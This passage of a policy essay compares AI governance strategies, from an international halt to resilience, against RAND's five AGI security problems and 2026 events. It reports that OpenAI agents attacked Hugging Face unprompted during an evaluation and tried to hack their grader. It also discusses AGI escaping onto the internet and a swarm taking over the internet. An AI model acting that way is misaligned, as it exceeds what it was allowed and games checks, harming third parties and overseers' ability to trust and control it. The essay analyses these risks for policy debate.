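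Resilience needs political will too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) argues that resilience requires governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, but that the US federal government is slow to adapt and finds it easier to justify intervening in AI companies than in society at large. The paper warns that if governments neglect resilience, they may later have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

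### When restricting access helps and when it harms

The argument about resilience matters most in practice when a government decides who may have powerful models. If AI is becoming superintelligent, restricting it to a few developers helps because governments can watch them. If AI is a normal technology, the same restriction concentrates economic power in a few companies. It also leaves many products relying on the same model, so an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They add that only the companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

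Agreeing on the first three groups of measures doesn't settle whether companies may publish a model's weights, which a government must either allow or forbid. Suppose forbidding publication lowers the risk of catastrophe by 6 points if AI becomes superintelligent soon but, because it concentrates power, raises the risk by 3 points if AI is normal. Forbidding it is then better if the chance of superintelligence soon is above one-third. If publication could lead to an irreversible disaster, and forbidding it lowered the risk by 20 points instead of 6, the threshold would fall to 13%. People who accept Narayanan and Kapoor's list of no-regret measures can therefore still disagree with them about open models, even if they think superintelligence is unlikely.

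Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to change course if necessary is also harder to act on here. A government can stop future releases, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Restrictions are easier to lift in principle, though a few companies that have grown powerful under them may prevent it.

Amodei's slowdown creates a similar conflict, because it would give regulators the power to block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model. If AI is as dangerous as he fears, that power could prevent a catastrophe. If it isn't, officials could use the power to protect established companies or favour political allies, and Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for several competing regulators would look wise. Amodei's wish to coordinate with China also conflicts with his wish to restrict its access to chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest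 Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* as calling the September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre of RAND gave the US Senate a way to check a strategy against several dangers at once. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. He listed five problems that AGI might cause:

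1. A sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that overwhelms an enemy's defences, could give whoever has it first a large advantage.
2. Widespread military use of AGI could change the balance of power between countries.
3. AGI could guide people without expertise through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
4. An AGI could become an independent actor on the world stage, for instance by escaping onto the internet.
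5. The race to build AGI could itself make war more likely.

None of the five strategies deals equally well with all of these problems. An American lead would help the United States with the first two but could worsen the fifth. Deterrence is meant to stop anyone from exploiting the first, though a mistaken attack would be an example of the fifth. Resilience is most useful against misuse by people without expertise. A slowdown gives researchers more time to work on keeping AI from acting on its own, unless that time runs out because a rival keeps going. A worldwide halt could prevent most of these problems while it lasted, though states that suspected one another of cheating might still come into conflict.

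NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) reports Mitre's warning that reducing one of the risks could unintentionally worsen another, which is the main danger of a strategy that fits only one future. He wanted the government to keep up with the technology, experiment with military uses, and plan for contingencies including losing control of an AI and China unexpectedly getting ahead. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) similarly advises humility about competing strategies and readiness to change them, because ideas that seem infeasible now may later seem obvious.

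Contingency plans go further than general resilience by preparing officials to take actions that would be too drastic to justify today. For example, a government could draft the terms of an emergency halt before deciding whether one is necessary. The plans still need a trigger and people with the authority to act on it.

### The test of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic ended its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic might seldom have such a lead. The change made it less plausible that a careful leading developer would pause alone.

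Accidents then persuaded companies to take steps they hadn't firmly promised. During an evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to hack the system that graded them. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and the Associated Press reported another pause in September. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

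These pauses show that leading companies will accept some delay while competing. But six weeks is only about a ninth of the shorter slowdown Amodei hoped for. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of 14 days, less than a quarter of the legal minimum he wants, and it describes its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, even though the head of its AI division, Demis Hassabis, had expressed support for Amodei's September proposal. Voluntary coordination across the industry therefore looks less plausible than a short pause at one company.

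Outside checks have made more progress. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access at Anthropic similar to that of employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have given less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Even partial access makes a slowdown easier to verify than it was a year ago.

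The attack on Hugging Face also tests the resilience argument. It happened before the agents' developer had released them for such work, which counts against the view that harm comes mainly from deployment. But the damage was small, and companies learned from it and changed their behaviour. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even that might be recoverable, so the incident is little evidence about whether the world could recover from the first great disaster.

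Relations between the United States and China improved, but neither country agreed to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI emergencies. They also agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides had not yet settled the details of the emergency channel.

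President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen that day and agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The only American account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and no written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi also called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it. The talks make an emergency hotline more plausible and perhaps reduce the danger that deterrence leads to an accidental war, but they give little support to a strategy that needs a binding treaty soon.

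Support for a halt grew in one part of Congress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development. The new Democratic majority may also make Amodei's law more likely to pass, but Trump can veto any of these measures, and his term ends in January 2029, just after the early world ends. Unless he changes his mind or two-thirds of both chambers override him, no American law to halt or slow AI will take effect in time for that world. A serious accident could change his mind, so an emergency plan may be worth more in the early world than a bill that needs several years of campaigning.

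The table summarises the strategies. Many of the assumptions, and most of the consequences if they fail, are inferences from how each strategy works.

| Strategy | Timelines and takeoff | Political will and leadership | Result if wrong | Effect of 2026 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Starts before many developers can build superintelligence | Strong will in the US, China and other capable states. The leader hardly matters | If AI is safe to build, lost benefits. If someone cheats, a possible advantage for the cheater | More support in Congress, but a binding treaty still looks unlikely soon |
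| Coordinated slowdown | Dangerous AI is close and resembles today's | Laws for all leading companies, and either Chinese cooperation or a long American lead | A lost lead, with too little safety research to show for it | Short pauses and outside checks more plausible, voluntary coordination less so |
| Keeping a lead | AI arrives before rivals catch up | A careful company or democracy leads and uses its lead for safety | A faster race, or power in very few hands | Less plausible that a leader will stop alone |
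| Deterrence | Takeoff is slow enough for rivals to notice and respond | States make credible threats and judge one another's projects correctly | No protection from a secret, fast takeoff, or a war over a harmless project | A hotline may reduce mistakes, but nobody has tested the threat |
| Resilience | AI spreads over decades, and people can recover from early disasters | Years of competent policymaking, with many developers and regulators | Less damage from ordinary accidents, but little protection from a takeover | Learning from accidents more plausible, the focus on deployment less so |
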